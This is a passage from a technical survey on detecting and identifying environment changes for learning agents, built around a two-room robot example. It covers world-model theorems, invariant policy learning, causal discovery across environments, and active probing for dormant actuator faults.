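The recovery method again relies on offering the agent a choice. Suppose an engineer tells the robot to make ten switches from the left room and lets it aim for either at least k successes or fewer than k. The robot takes a different first action for each aim. If it picks the more probable aim, it will choose "at least 9" when k is 9 but not "at least 10" when k is 10. The engineer can then infer that its success rate is between about 0.84 and 0.93.

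Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's behavior reveals nothing about the environment's dynamics if its goals concern only the next state. A robot in the left room that wants to be in the right room one step later should try to switch rooms however unreliable its motor is, so its choice doesn't reveal how reliable the motor is. In their experiments, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

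Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this theorem to stochastic agents and partially observed environments, and weakens the generality requirement. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) challenges the idea of competence at every goal by proving that, for an imperfect agent, one can construct a goal on which its failure rate exceeds any useful limit. But good performance on a set of goals built around one transition is enough to show that the agent's model of that transition is accurate. This is consistent with the 2025 proof, which uses only a small set of goals although the theorem is stated for all of them.

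These later results concern how actions change the state in an environment that stays the same. They don't imply that the agent could cope if the motor or the camera changed.

### Relying on what stays the same

An engineer may not need low regret in every environment. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, look for a policy that maximizes expected reward in the worst environment. They study a bandit problem in which the agent sees only part of the context. Environments may differ in how the context arises but not in how context and action produce the reward.

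Suppose the robot's camera shows the wrong room 20% of the time in every warehouse, and a second sensor reports the colour of the floor. The colour indicates the correct room in 95% of episodes in one training warehouse and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in a new warehouse, where the colours are mostly reversed. The table gives the expected reward of three policies.

| Policy | Colour correct in 95% | Colour correct in 90% | Colour correct in 10% |
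|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the floor colour | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.120 |
| Follow the camera | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Best policy for that warehouse | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

A robot trained on the pooled records with both sensors as input would learn to follow the floor colour. The camera is less accurate in training, but its relation to the reward is stable. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of observed variables invariant if, under a policy that uses only those variables, the distribution of reward given them is the same in every environment. This is similar to S-admissibility in selection diagrams, but they search for such sets in data instead of deriving them from a known graph.

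They test each possible set of variables in four steps:

1. Choose a test policy that uses only the variables in the set.
2. Resample the log so that its actions look as if they came from the test policy. Each record gets a weight equal to the probability of its action under the test policy divided by the probability under the policy that produced the log.
3. Pool the environments and fit one model that predicts the reward from the variables in the set.
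4. Check whether the prediction errors differ between environments. If they do, reject the set.

For each set that passes, the method learns the best policy that uses only those variables. It then returns the policy with the highest estimated reward.

Without the resampling, the test could reject a good set. Suppose the robot followed the floor colour while the engineers were collecting the log. When the camera showed left, the robot's average reward was 0.865 in one training warehouse and 0.820 in the other, although the camera works equally well in both. The difference comes from the actions, which depended on the colour. If the robot always switches, the average is 0.823 in both.

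### When invariance protects a policy

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, if an invariant set exists, the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action. The robot earns 0.75 by following its camera, compared with 0.66 by always switching.

Under stronger conditions, no policy of any kind has a better worst case. Every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. For each environment, there must also be another with the same distribution of observed variables in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones. The second condition means the shifts must be severe enough to make the floor colour useless. If the colour were correct in at least 85% of episodes in every warehouse, following it would earn at least 0.795, and relying on the camera would give up reward without improving the worst case.

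Sometimes no invariant set exists. If the starting room's distribution also differs between warehouses, the camera is no longer invariant. A weaker motor violates a more basic assumption of the framework, that the room and the action produce the reward in the same way in every warehouse. If the robot could see everything relevant, it wouldn't need invariance, because pooling the data and using all the variables would already give the best policy.

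The training environments also have to differ enough to expose the unstable variables. When the floor looks like a right room's, a switch earns 0.19 on average in one training warehouse and 0.26 in the other. An engineer would need about 460 such episodes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With less data, the floor colour could pass the test, even though the same switch would earn 0.86 in the new warehouse.

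In simulations by Saengkyongam and colleagues, the invariant policy's regret stayed bounded as test environments moved away from the training ones, while the regret of a policy that used all the variables did not. The test became better at rejecting unstable sets as the amount of data grew. It also improved when the same amount of data came from more training environments.

Their study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients, is less encouraging. The dataset covers about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups, which they sorted into four clusters as stand-ins for continents. They trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth. The invariant method did about as well as methods that ignored the environments. They also looked for causes of the reward by taking the variables common to every set that passed, but found none.

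They then made the problem harder by hiding two genetic factors and adding an artificial feature whose relation to those factors varied between clusters. The invariant method now beat the others in most test clusters, but in one of the four it failed to discard the artificial feature. The researchers suggest the other three clusters may not have differed enough. In this study, the method therefore helped only where they had built in the kind of instability it is designed to handle. They left multi-step problems to future work.

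### Worst-case reward and regret

An invariant policy can withstand shifts without a causal model. This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns regret rather than a guaranteed level of performance. Following the camera guarantees the robot 0.75 in all three warehouses, but its regret is 0.135 in one and about 0.09 in the others. The behavior of an agent with that much regret reveals little about its environment, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to have an accurate model.

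The two standards also require different information. For the invariant policy, an engineer needs logs from several environments, a label for each environment and a stable set of variables, but no information about the new warehouse. However, the robot then can't use any information in the unstable variables. The best policy for the new warehouse is to stay only when the camera shows the right room and the floor colour indicates the left one, which earns 0.842. To find that policy, the robot would need to be told that the colours were reversed, or have data from which it could infer this.

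## Identifying the changed mechanism from recorded data

To infer that the floor colours are reversed, the robot has to solve an inverse problem, which is to identify the mechanisms that differ between two environments using data from both. A change-point test can only show when the data changed, but research on causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, has solved parts of this problem. How much can be inferred about the changed mechanisms depends mainly on whether the data include the true state.

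### Adding the environment to the graph

In *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pool the data from all environments and add a column, E, that records which environment each row came from. Their method, CD-NOD, treats E as a variable in the graph. If a variable's mechanism is the same in every environment, the variable is independent of E given its causes. If it depends on E whatever other variables we condition on, its mechanism has changed.

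Suppose a floor sensor records the two-room robot's true room, and its motor weakens so that "switch" succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. The average reward falls from 0.93 to 0.65, so the reward depends on E. But a robot that ends in the right room earns 1 in both environments, so the reward no longer depends on E once we know the next room. The next room still depends on E even when we know the starting room and the action, which suggests that the motor changed.

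CD-NOD doesn't need the graph in advance. It finds the links in three steps:

1. Link every pair of variables, including E.
2. Remove the link between a variable and E if the two are independent given some set of the other variables.
3. Remove the link between two other variables if they are independent given some set of the rest, which may include E.

Any variable that is still linked to E has a changed mechanism. The third step allows E in the set because pooling the data can create false links. Suppose the camera never errs in the old warehouse but errs 20% of the time in the new one, where the motor is also weaker. If the robot acts at random and each warehouse supplies half the data, 30% of all switches fail, but 50% of switches that follow a wrong image fail, because every wrong image comes from the new warehouse. Within either warehouse, a wrong image does not make a switch more likely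 to fail.

Huang and colleagues use a test that can detect any form of dependence, since a mechanism can change in ways that leave correlations with E at zero. For example, a motor might keep the same average speed but become more erratic. Detecting small changes still requires a lot of data. An engineer needs about 200 switches from each environment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 at the 5% significance level.

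### Markov, faithfulness and AdaRL's theorem

These steps assume the Markov condition and faithfulness, which connect the graph to the data. The Markov condition requires that two variables be independent in the data whenever the graph separates them. Faithfulness requires the converse, that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies.

Faithfulness fails when changes cancel each other out. Suppose the motor's success rate falls to 0.5 and the chance of starting in the left room falls from 0.7 to 0.14. The robot then ends in the right room with probability 1 − 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93, exactly as before. CD-NOD would find that the next room is independent of E, remove the link between them and miss the motor fault.

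It also fails when one variable determines another. The robot's reward reveals the next room exactly, so the next room is independent of E given the reward, and the reward is independent of E given the next room. With the weak motor, CD-NOD would remove both links and find no change. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every mechanism contains some noise.

Suppose instead that the owner rewards the robot only 80% of the time when it ends in the right room. After an unrewarded switch from the left room, the robot is in the right room with probability 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64 if the motor is good and 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17 if it is weak. The next room now depends on E even when we know the reward, but the reward doesn't depend on E when we know the next room. This pattern also shows that the arrow runs from the room to the reward, which time order alone could not show.

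An engineer who knows each variable's causes can avoid both failures by testing whether the variable's distribution, given only those causes, differs between environments. Given the starting room and the action, the motor's success rate is 0.9 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

Biwei Huang and colleagues later used CD-NOD's result in AdaRL, the method with separate change factors. Their Theorem 1 applies when the agent observes the states, which makes the problem an MDP. Even if the change factors are unobserved, the data then determine AdaRL's masks for the states and the reward under the Markov condition and faithfulness, including which of these mechanisms differ between environments.

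The proof pools data across environments and uses the environment index in place of the unknown change factors. CD-NOD's theorem identifies which variables are linked, and time order determines the direction of each link, since every arrow in AdaRL's model runs from one step to the next. Identifying the change factors again requires faithfulness, because a changed mechanism must remain dependent on the index no matter which other variables are held fixed. Huang and colleagues state that if this fails, the method may find only some of the changed mechanisms.

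The theorem concerns what could be determined from unlimited data. It includes no observation mechanism, so it can't help an engineer who suspects that the camera has changed. It also requires data in which the agent tries its actions. The log contains no evidence about a mechanism that the policy never uses, so detecting a change in that mechanism requires active probing.

### Sparse shifts and unknown targets

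The target of an intervention is the variable whose mechanism it changes. The researcher knows the target in a designed experiment, but in deployment the engineer has to find it, often by assuming that few mechanisms change at once. This assumption is called sparse mechanism shift.

CD-NOD makes a version of this assumption, because faithfulness leads to a graph with as few links to E as the data allow. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) defends sparsity by citing shifts caused by interventions, such as biological experiments that usually alter one feature at a time. This argument works well for a motor that fails in the middle of a job, but it is weaker for a move from a simulator to a real warehouse, where friction, lighting and delays may all change together.

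*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes several methods for handling unknown shifts, including Joint Causal Inference (2020), which extends the idea of an environment column to context variables in general, such as the season or the make of the robot. An arrow from a context variable to another variable marks a mechanism that changes with the context, so learning the graph also identifies which mechanisms changed.

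A 2015 method, backShift, handles linear systems and allows hidden confounders. It assumes that environments add random shifts to the variables but do not change the coefficients or the background noise. Subtracting one environment's covariances from another's then removes the contribution of the background noise, including the effect of the confounders.

Suppose a robot's speed is twice its motor voltage plus a hidden term with variance 1, and the same hidden term also raises the voltage. The environment adds noise to the voltage, with variance 1 in the old warehouse and 3 in the new one.

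| | Old | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of voltage | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance of voltage and speed | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Slope of speed on voltage | 2.5 | 2.25 | |

The ordinary slope is wrong in both warehouses and differs between them, so it looks as if the motor had changed. The ratio of the differences, 4 / 2, gives the true coefficient of 2. However, the same differences would appear if speed produced voltage with a coefficient of 0.5 and the shift affected speed. The engineer has to already know which variable causes the other or find environments with other shifts, which is why backShift requires the shifts to vary enough.

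Invariant causal prediction, introduced in 2016, is a method for finding the causes of a variable whose mechanism stays the same across environments. It first finds every set of predictors whose relation to that variable is stable across environments, then keeps only the predictors common to all these sets. If the environments differ too little, many sets meet this condition and they may have no predictor in common, as happened in the warfarin study.

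Data from more environments don't always help identify an outcome's direct causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) simulates five environments with sparse shifts under two kinds of mechanism. When the mechanism has no upper limit, a shift in any cause changes the outcome. When it levels off, one cause can push the outcome to its maximum, after which shifts in the other causes have no effect and the data don't identify the direct causes. Similarly, a log of a motor already at full power can't show whether more voltage would matter.

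Once the engineer has located the changes, the attribution methods described earlier can estimate how much each contributed. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) takes a graph learned from data and applies the 2021 method for explaining a changed distribution. For the robot with the weak motor, replacing the transition mechanism lowers the chance of ending in the right room from 0.93 to 0.65, and replacing any other mechanism has no effect. With finite data, unchanged mechanisms will seem to contribute a little, because two fitted versions of the same mechanism are never exactly equal.

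### Shifts that appear because the log is incomplete

CD-NOD allows a hidden common cause if its value is fixed within each environment. For example, the cause could be constant cold in one warehouse, which slows the motor and dims the camera. Both variables are then linked to E, and the method can detect that they share a cause.

The robot's battery doesn't qualify, because its charge varies from episode to episode. Suppose "switch" succeeds with probability 0.9 on a full battery and 0.3 on a low one, and the camera errs 40% of the time when the battery is low but never when it is full. If the share of episodes with a low battery rises from one half to three quarters, the average success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the camera's error rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The mechanisms behind "switch" and the camera both seem to have changed, although only the mechanism that sets the charge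 changed.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* calls the change in the charge an intrinsic shift and the changes in the recorded variables observed shifts. It makes the same distinction for selection, where some cases are missing from the log. Suppose the new warehouse deletes half of all episodes that end without a reward. Among the rest, a switch from the left room succeeds with probability 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.947, so the motor seems to have improved even though no mechanism in the robot or the warehouse has changed. CD-NOD's assumptions rule out this kind of selection.

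Even with a hidden common cause, the data may be enough to locate a change if only one thing has changed. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) considers a treatment, an outcome and a hidden confounder in two environments. The data can show whether the change is in the confounder's effect on one of the other two variables or in the random variation of the confounder or the treatment. They determine the treatment's effect uniquely in the first case and narrow it to two candidates in the second. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a single change, because the effect is not identifiable if the random variation of both the confounder and the treatment has changed.

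### The mirrored camera

In all these cases, the log contained the robot's true room. Without the floor sensor, a change in the camera can hide a change in the rooms. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which the chance of starting in the left room falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the camera becomes mirrored, so that each room looks like the other. The first image shows the left room with probability 0.7 both before and after the change. A record of both rooms and images would reveal the change, because the probability of being in the left room and seeing a left image falls from 0.7 to 0.

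They add that the agent's mirrored movements can reveal the change once it acts. This is true of a robot with the commands "go left" and "go right", since after "go right" the image would move to the left. The two-room robot has only "switch" and "stay", which work the same way from either room. When it sees a left image and switches, the next image shows right with probability 0.9, as before. The robot therefore can't detect the change from its images, however long the episode, but it can from its rewards, because following the camera now earns 0.07 instead of 0.93.

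The rewards show that something has changed, but even the full log of images, actions and rewards may not be enough to identify which mechanisms changed. The table compares an environment in which only the camera has changed, so that its images are mirrored, with one in which the camera is intact but two other mechanisms have changed.

| | Mirrored camera | Intact camera |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting in the left room | 0.7 | 0.3 |
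| Image in the left room | Right | Left |
| Image in the right room | Left | Right |
| Chance that "switch" succeeds, from either room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Room that earns the reward | Right | Left |
| Mechanisms changed | Camera | Starting room, reward |

The two accounts give every possible log the same probability. To prove this, take any sequence of rooms under the first account and swap the names "left" and "right" to get a sequence under the second:

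1. **Starting room:** The first account starts in the right room with probability 0.3, and the second starts in the left room with probability 0.3. The same holds for the other pair, at 0.7.
2. **Image:** A mirrored camera in the right room and an intact one in the left room both show left, so each image is the same.
3. **Action:** The policy has access only to past images, actions and rewards. These are the same so far, so it chooses each action with the same probability.
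4. **Next room:** "Switch" succeeds with probability 0.9 from either room and "stay" never moves the robot, so swapping the names leaves the probability of each move unchanged.
5. **Reward:** The first account pays for the right room exactly when the second pays for the left, so each reward is the same.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for the rest of the episode, so each sequence of rooms under one account matches exactly one sequence under the other, with the same log and the same probability. The probability of a log is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that could have produced it. Both accounts therefore give every log the same probability, under every policy and for any number of steps. They can't be distinguished by collecting more data or by choosing between the two actions differently.

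The best policy in this warehouse is the same under both accounts: stay when the image shows left and switch when it shows right, which earns 0.93. But the value of a repair depends on which account is correct. If the robot keeps its old policy and the engineer installs a new camera, its expected reward rises from 0.03 to 0.93 under the first account and stays at 0.03 under the second. Attribution by Shapley values doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it assigns the whole fall of 0.90 to the camera under the first account and to the owner's reward rule under the second.

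### Why sparsity doesn't settle the question

Sparsity favours the mirrored camera, which needs one change instead of two. But both accounts fit the data equally well, so any preference between them comes from the engineer's prior beliefs. Suppose the engineer thinks a camera becomes mirrored in one move out of 1,000, starting positions change in this way in one out of ten, and owners reverse the reward in one out of twenty. If these events are independent, the two-change account is almost six times as probable as the mirrored camera. Choosing the account with fewer changes is therefore reasonable only if the changes are about equally rare.

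Preferring the account with the fewest changes can also lead to the wrong one. In the example by Wibowo and colleagues, both the starting room and the camera had changed. Renaming the rooms turns this into an account in which the starting probabilities and camera are unchanged, but the owner now pays for the left room. An engineer who preferred the sparser account would wrongly attribute the shift to the owner.

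### What breaks the tie

A trusted sensor is the simplest remedy. The two accounts place the robot in different rooms at every step, so a single reliable reading from a floor sensor, together with the image, is enough to determine which account is correct.

A known reward rule works too. If the owner confirms that only the right room earns a reward, the second account is impossible, and the engineer can infer from each reward where the robot ended up. Reliable information about the starting rooms would serve the same purpose.

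Data from several environments help if the engineer knows which mechanisms move with the robot, such as its camera, and which stay with the warehouse, such as the starting rooms and the reward rule. Without that knowledge they don't help, because one can rename the rooms separately in each environment. The engineer can test the camera by returning the robot to the old warehouse with its old policy, where its reward will be 0.03 if the camera is mirrored and 0.93 if it isn't.

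The principle of independent mechanisms can also provide evidence about which mechanism changed. Suppose that in each of ten warehouses, the images and rewards are either both normal or both reversed. A camera that is sometimes mirrored explains this with one mechanism. The other explanation is that the starting rooms and the reward rule change together every time. If each were equally likely to change or not, independently of the other, the probability that they would both change or both stay the same in all ten warehouses is 1/1,024. This is much stronger evidence than a count of changes in one warehouse, but it depends on the assumption of independence, and one company policy could easily change both.

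Restricting the functions can also help identify the changed mechanism. Suppose "switch" succeeds with probability 0.9 from the left room but 0.8 from the right, and the engineer knows that the motor hasn't changed. When the image shows the left room, switches will succeed 80% of the time if the camera is mirrored and 90% if it is intact. The names of the rooms are no longer interchangeable, so the engineer can determine whether the camera is mirrored after observing enough switches.

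However, a false restriction can lead to the wrong conclusion. An engineer might assume that a camera is right more often than wrong, which seems safe and rules out one of the two accounts. If the camera is mirrored, the engineer will confidently and wrongly conclude that the owner has reversed the reward.

### What theorems guarantee for hidden states

Theorems about hidden states usually guarantee recovery up to some relabelling. Yang and colleagues prove "component-wise" identifiability for CSR, which adds state variables when change factors are not enough. This means each learned variable corresponds to one true variable through an invertible function. For example, a model might learn how much battery charge the robot has used instead of how much is left, but it can't blend charge and position into one variable.

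Swapping the names of two rooms is an invertible function of a single variable. A guarantee that each variable can be recovered up to such a function therefore does not solve the mirrored-camera problem unless something else fixes the room names in both environments.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The learned variables must be independent of each other given the previous state, and the way the states evolve must vary enough to distinguish the variables. The image and reward together must preserve all the information about the state. A dirty camera whose wrong images look exactly like correct ones would violate this condition unless the reward revealed the room. To recover the arrows between the hidden variables as well, Yang and colleagues again assume the Markov condition and faithfulness.

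These conditions cover a single environment. A second theorem, about the change factors, assumes that each new state is a linear function of the old state, the action and the change factor, plus noise. It also assumes that the model has already recovered the states in the sense above and that the learned initial state equals the true one. Under these assumptions, the data determine each change factor up to an invertible function.

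That last assumption, a fixed initial state, matters because a change in the initial state can produce the same log as a change in the sensor. Suppose a robot in a corridor is at position s metres, and each action moves it by a metres, so that s′ = s + a + d, where d is drift caused by the slope of the floor. Its camera reports o = s + b, where b is its mounting error. If d changes from 0 to 0.1, every recorded step becomes 0.1 metres longer, wherever the robot started. But if every camera reading in the new environment is 2 metres higher than expected, the camera may have moved by 2 metres, or the robot may have started 2 metres further along. If the reward doesn't depend on position, the log is the same in both cases. Fixing the initial state rules out the second explanation by assumption, and with it one of the five kinds of shift.

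A third theorem covers variables that are missing from the old model, such as the enemies in harder CoinRun levels. A new variable is identifiable from the data if it is a smooth function of the current image and the next reward and meets the conditions of the first theorem. An enemy visible on the screen may qualify, but one beyond the edge of the screen would not, because neither the image nor the reward contains information about it yet.

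Yang and colleagues do not prove that the data determine the dynamics factor when the dynamics are nonlinear, but in their experiments the learned factor rose or fell steadily with the true one. This is enough to rank environments by gravity, for example, and a policy that takes the factor as an input can adapt even if the factor's units are unknown. An engineer who wants the actual value of gravity has to measure it independently in at least some environments.

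## Probing for changes that ordinary behaviour hides

Some changes leave no evidence in the log because the agent's policy never uses the mechanism that changed. Suppose a robot arm slides boxes along a shelf without turning its wrist. If the wrist motor loses half its strength, the arm's movements, images and rewards do not change. The fault matters only when the arm gets a job that requires the wrist.

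In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) use the term "dormant change" for a change that ordinary behaviour hides, and they propose a way to find such changes before anyone has chosen the next job.

### Why more passive data cannot help

A change is dormant under a policy π if

P_old(τ | π) = P_new(τ | π)

for every trajectory τ, meaning every possible sequence of states and actions between the change and the next task. For the arm, let a be the command to the wrist and g the motor's effectiveness, so that the wrist turns by g × a. The current policy always sends a = 0, so the wrist turns by 0 whether g is 1 or 0.5. More generally, a change is dormant if the policy never reaches a combination of state and action for which the old and new dynamics differ.

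The two-room robot's usual policy never switches from the right room, so if a worn gear lowers the success rate of that switch from 0.9 to 0.3, the robot still earns 0.93 and passes every test on its records. If the owner then starts rewarding the left room instead, the best policy earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, compared with 0.97 if the gear were sound.

The KL divergence between the old and new records is zero here, so a detector such as CUSUM gains no evidence however long it runs. But each forced switch from the right room contributes a divergence of 1.03, so about seven of them would be enough for CUSUM to reach the earlier threshold of 6.9. If the robot made this move by accident once in 1,000 episodes, the change would not be strictly dormant, but detecting it would take about 6,700 episodes.

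Passive diagnosis can still work for mechanisms in constant use. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a network that estimates the probability of a fault in each of a legged robot's twelve leg joints from a short history of leg observations. A walking robot keeps moving those joints, but a wrist at rest would give the same approach no motion from which to infer a fault.

### From a probe to a decision

Nguyen and Huynh's method is Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT). "Transport" here means reusing evidence from diagnosis during recovery, not the calculation with selection diagrams. The method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed, and that the change reduces its effectiveness g. It has a limited budget for probes and works as follows:

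1. Choose a probe from a fixed library of short command sequences, each aimed at one mechanism. EG-MPT picks the probe with the largest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost, where the risk gives more weight to mechanisms that future tasks are likely to need.
2. Compare the response with two predictions, one for a healthy mechanism and one for a fault of known size. Write r for the observed response minus the healthy prediction, and h for the fault prediction minus the healthy one. The score is S = ⟨r, h⟩ / ‖h‖, which measures how far the response has moved in the direction of the predicted fault.
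3. Sort the score into one of a few ranges and update the belief b(i) that the fault is in mechanism i. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is proportional to p(range | i) × b(i), with probabilities from calibration trials.
4. Update the estimate of g only if the observed range is more probable under a fault in the targeted mechanism than under no fault. This condition is the "evidence gate".
5. If the belief triggers an alarm, spend a second budget on recovery probes, favouring mechanisms whose uncertain effectiveness matters most to future tasks.
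6. Prepare a corrected policy for each possible task, along with a lower limit on its return. Once the task is known, use the corrected policy if this limit is high enough, and a fallback policy otherwise.

Suppose the model predicts that a pulse will turn a healthy wrist by 10° and a wrist at 35% effectiveness by 3.5°, and the wrist actually turns by 5°. Then r = −5, h = −6.5 and S = 5. Suppose also that a score in this range has probability 0.6 if the wrist is faulty and 0.05 otherwise. If the prior probabilities were 0.1 for a wrist fault, 0.1 for an elbow fault and 0.8 for no fault, the updated probabilities are 0.57, 0.05 and 0.38.

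The gate opens because 0.6 is greater than 0.05. The deviation is 5 / 6.5 = 0.77 times the predicted one, so the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 0.77 × 0.65 = 0.5. If the wrist had turned by 9.8°, the gate would probably have stayed closed, and EG-MPT would not have used a chance deviation to estimate the size of a fault.

To correct the policy, EG-MPT multiplies each command by c = E[G] / E[G²], where G is the uncertain effectiveness. This choice of c minimizes the expected squared mismatch (Gc − 1)². If the wrist's effectiveness is 0.5 with probability 0.57 and 1 otherwise, c is 1.25. If further probes made the fault certain, c would rise to 2.

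The lower limit on return is L = μ − σ√((1 − α) / α), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return and α is the permitted chance of the return falling below L. With α = 0.1, L is three standard deviations below the mean. If the task requires a return of 0.85, a predicted mean of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02 passes, because L = 0.88. With a standard deviation of 0.04, L drops to 0.82 and the fallback is used.

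### What the propositions guarantee

Nguyen and Huynh prove three propositions. One says that errors in estimating the size of a fault cannot affect the search for its location. Take two runs with the same random events and different rules for estimating size, and let b_t and b′_t be their location beliefs after t probes. Then

sup_t ‖b_t − b′_t‖ = 0,

and both runs choose the same probes and stop at the same time. The reason is simply that the size estimate never enters steps 1 to 3. The result does not imply that the location is correct, because the calibration in step 3 could be wrong too.

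The other two concern the value of keeping the size evidence. Let R₀ be the expected squared mismatch without this evidence and R₁ the mismatch with it, and let c₀ and c₁ be the corresponding corrections. If effectiveness is always at least g_min, then

g_min² × E[Var(c₁ | F₀)] ≤ R₀ − R₁ ≤ E[(c₀ − c₁)²],

where F₀ is the information available without the size evidence. Suppose the wrist's effectiveness is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and the evidence reveals which. The single best correction without it is 1.92, and the exact corrections are 2.5 and 1.67. The mismatch falls by 0.038, which lies between the limits of 0.028 and 0.199. Evidence that leaves the correction unchanged has no value by this measure, however much it narrows the estimate.

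The remaining proposition extends this to the whole decision. With the same recovery budget, the best strategy that can use the size evidence does at least as well as the best strategy without it, because an ideal agent could ignore the evidence. Both results require a correct probability model. The remaining proposition also applies only to ideal strategies, whereas EG-MPT chooses its probes one at a time without planning the full sequence.

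### Results in simulation

The main tests used six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one actuator that the current behaviour never used dropped to 35% effectiveness. Each later task was to reproduce a movement that needs one specific actuator. A return of 1 means perfect tracking. Nguyen and Huynh compared EG-MPT with seven other ways of choosing probes, all with the same library, calibration data and budgets. Only EG-MPT carried evidence about the size of the change over into recovery. In the table, "best alternative" means whichever of the seven did best on that measurement.

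| Robot | Faults detected: EG-MPT / best alternative | Return: EG-MPT / best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 55.5% / 32.5% | 0.973 / 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% / 33.5% | 0.987 / 0.969 |
| Hopper | 98.5% / 98.5% | 0.994 / 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16.5% / 24.0% | 0.992 / 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 99.5% / 99.5% | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% / 77.0% | 0.991 / 0.960 |

EG-MPT had the highest return on four robots, but better detection did not always lead to a higher return. On Humanoid, one alternative detected no faults and still had a return of 0.993. Humanoid has sixteen actuators that could be faulty and each task needs only one, so a missed fault affects few tasks. The average return over tasks is therefore a poor measure of readiness for the one task that needs the faulty actuator.

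Size evidence was most useful when recovery data were scarce. In a test without recovery probes on four of the robots, EG-MPT had a return of 0.906, compared with 0.770 for the best alternative. (These returns appear to cover only tasks that the fault affects, which would explain why they are lower than those in the table.) EG-MPT also detected more faults when it had more time before the next task. In another set of four robots, it detected 20% of faults with two opportunities to probe after the change and 69% with six.

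The lower limits on return were less reliable than intended. With α = 0.1, returns should fall below the limit at most 10% of the time, but on four robots they did so 15.4% of the time. In two versions of a simulated walking task, with fault sizes absent from calibration, the figure was 26.7%. Removing the evidence gate raised it only slightly, to 29.3%, but greatly increased deployment, because the agent used the fallback in 15% of cases instead of 64%.

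Several other tests exposed limits of the method:

- For mild faults, the response was hard to tell from noise. At 70% effectiveness in a walking and a driving task, EG-MPT did no better than the best alternatives.
- When calibration used a single fault size and the actual faults had others, EG-MPT usually corrected the faults better. But its regret over all trials, including those with no fault, was higher than the best alternative's at every size tested.
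- Among eleven small simulated plants, EG-MPT made the most accurate corrections in nine but ranked fifth of eight methods on a battery pack. The battery's response levels off and depends on its charge, which violates the assumed relation between response and effectiveness.
- On a simulated power grid, some corrections called for faster changes in output than a generator could deliver.
- In inventory control, where a fault means that a supplier delivers only part of an order, EG-MPT's rate of false claims of readiness was 4% to 8%. The best alternative's was about 1% or less.

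These tests also gave EG-MPT advantages that a deployed robot may lack. Each probe started from a saved state that the simulator could restore. In the main tests, the researchers trained the predictive models on 500,000 recorded transitions for each robot and also had 100 labelled calibration episodes. Labelled faults are easy to produce in a simulator, but on real hardware somebody would have to damage or restrain the machine.

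The beliefs are also restricted to one changed mechanism. If the wrist and the elbow had both weakened, no hypothesis on the list would be correct, and evidence of a weak wrist would count against a weak elbow.

### Other ways of choosing probes

Engineers have long chosen inputs that make a system's parameters easier to estimate, a practice known as active system identification. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, applied it to robots that train in a simulator with some wrong physical parameters. In simulation, the robot learns an exploration policy that maximizes Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish nearby parameter values. It runs this policy for one real episode, corrects the simulator to match the resulting data, and trains for its task in the corrected simulator.

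For the wrist, a pulse of size a with measurement noise σ provides Fisher information of a² / σ² about g, so no unbiased estimate of g can have a standard error below σ / a. With noise of 1°, the standard error is at least 0.1 for a 10° pulse and 0.2 for a 5° pulse. A policy that keeps a at zero provides no information about g, which is the dormant case.

On a real robot arm, Memmel and colleagues' method balanced a rod with an unknown mass distribution in six of nine attempts. A policy trained across many simulated mass distributions, without the exploratory episode, failed all nine. In a game that involves sliding a puck into a zone, the method succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other policy in three. These samples are small, but both tests used real hardware. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) extended the approach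 to legged robots by optimizing the commands given to a policy with several behaviours.

ASID is given its task in advance and assumes that some parameters need estimating. EG-MPT must first determine whether and where anything has changed, while the next task is still unknown. When Nguyen and Huynh adapted ASID's criterion to their own setting, it detected 43% of faults on four robots, compared with 76% for EG-MPT.

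Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure how well a sequence of inputs can distinguish faults. For each false hypothesis, they average the squared distance between its predicted measurements and those of the true hypothesis, scaled by the uncertainty. The "diagnosability" is the smallest of these averages. It is zero if some false hypothesis predicts the same measurements as the true one, as when two systems differ only in an input that the controller never uses.

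Their active method chooses inputs by the geometric mean of the distances between all pairs of hypotheses, which is 0 if an input leaves any pair indistinguishable. An arithmetic mean could still favour such an input. For example, it would rank distances of 10 and 0 above distances of 3 and 3.

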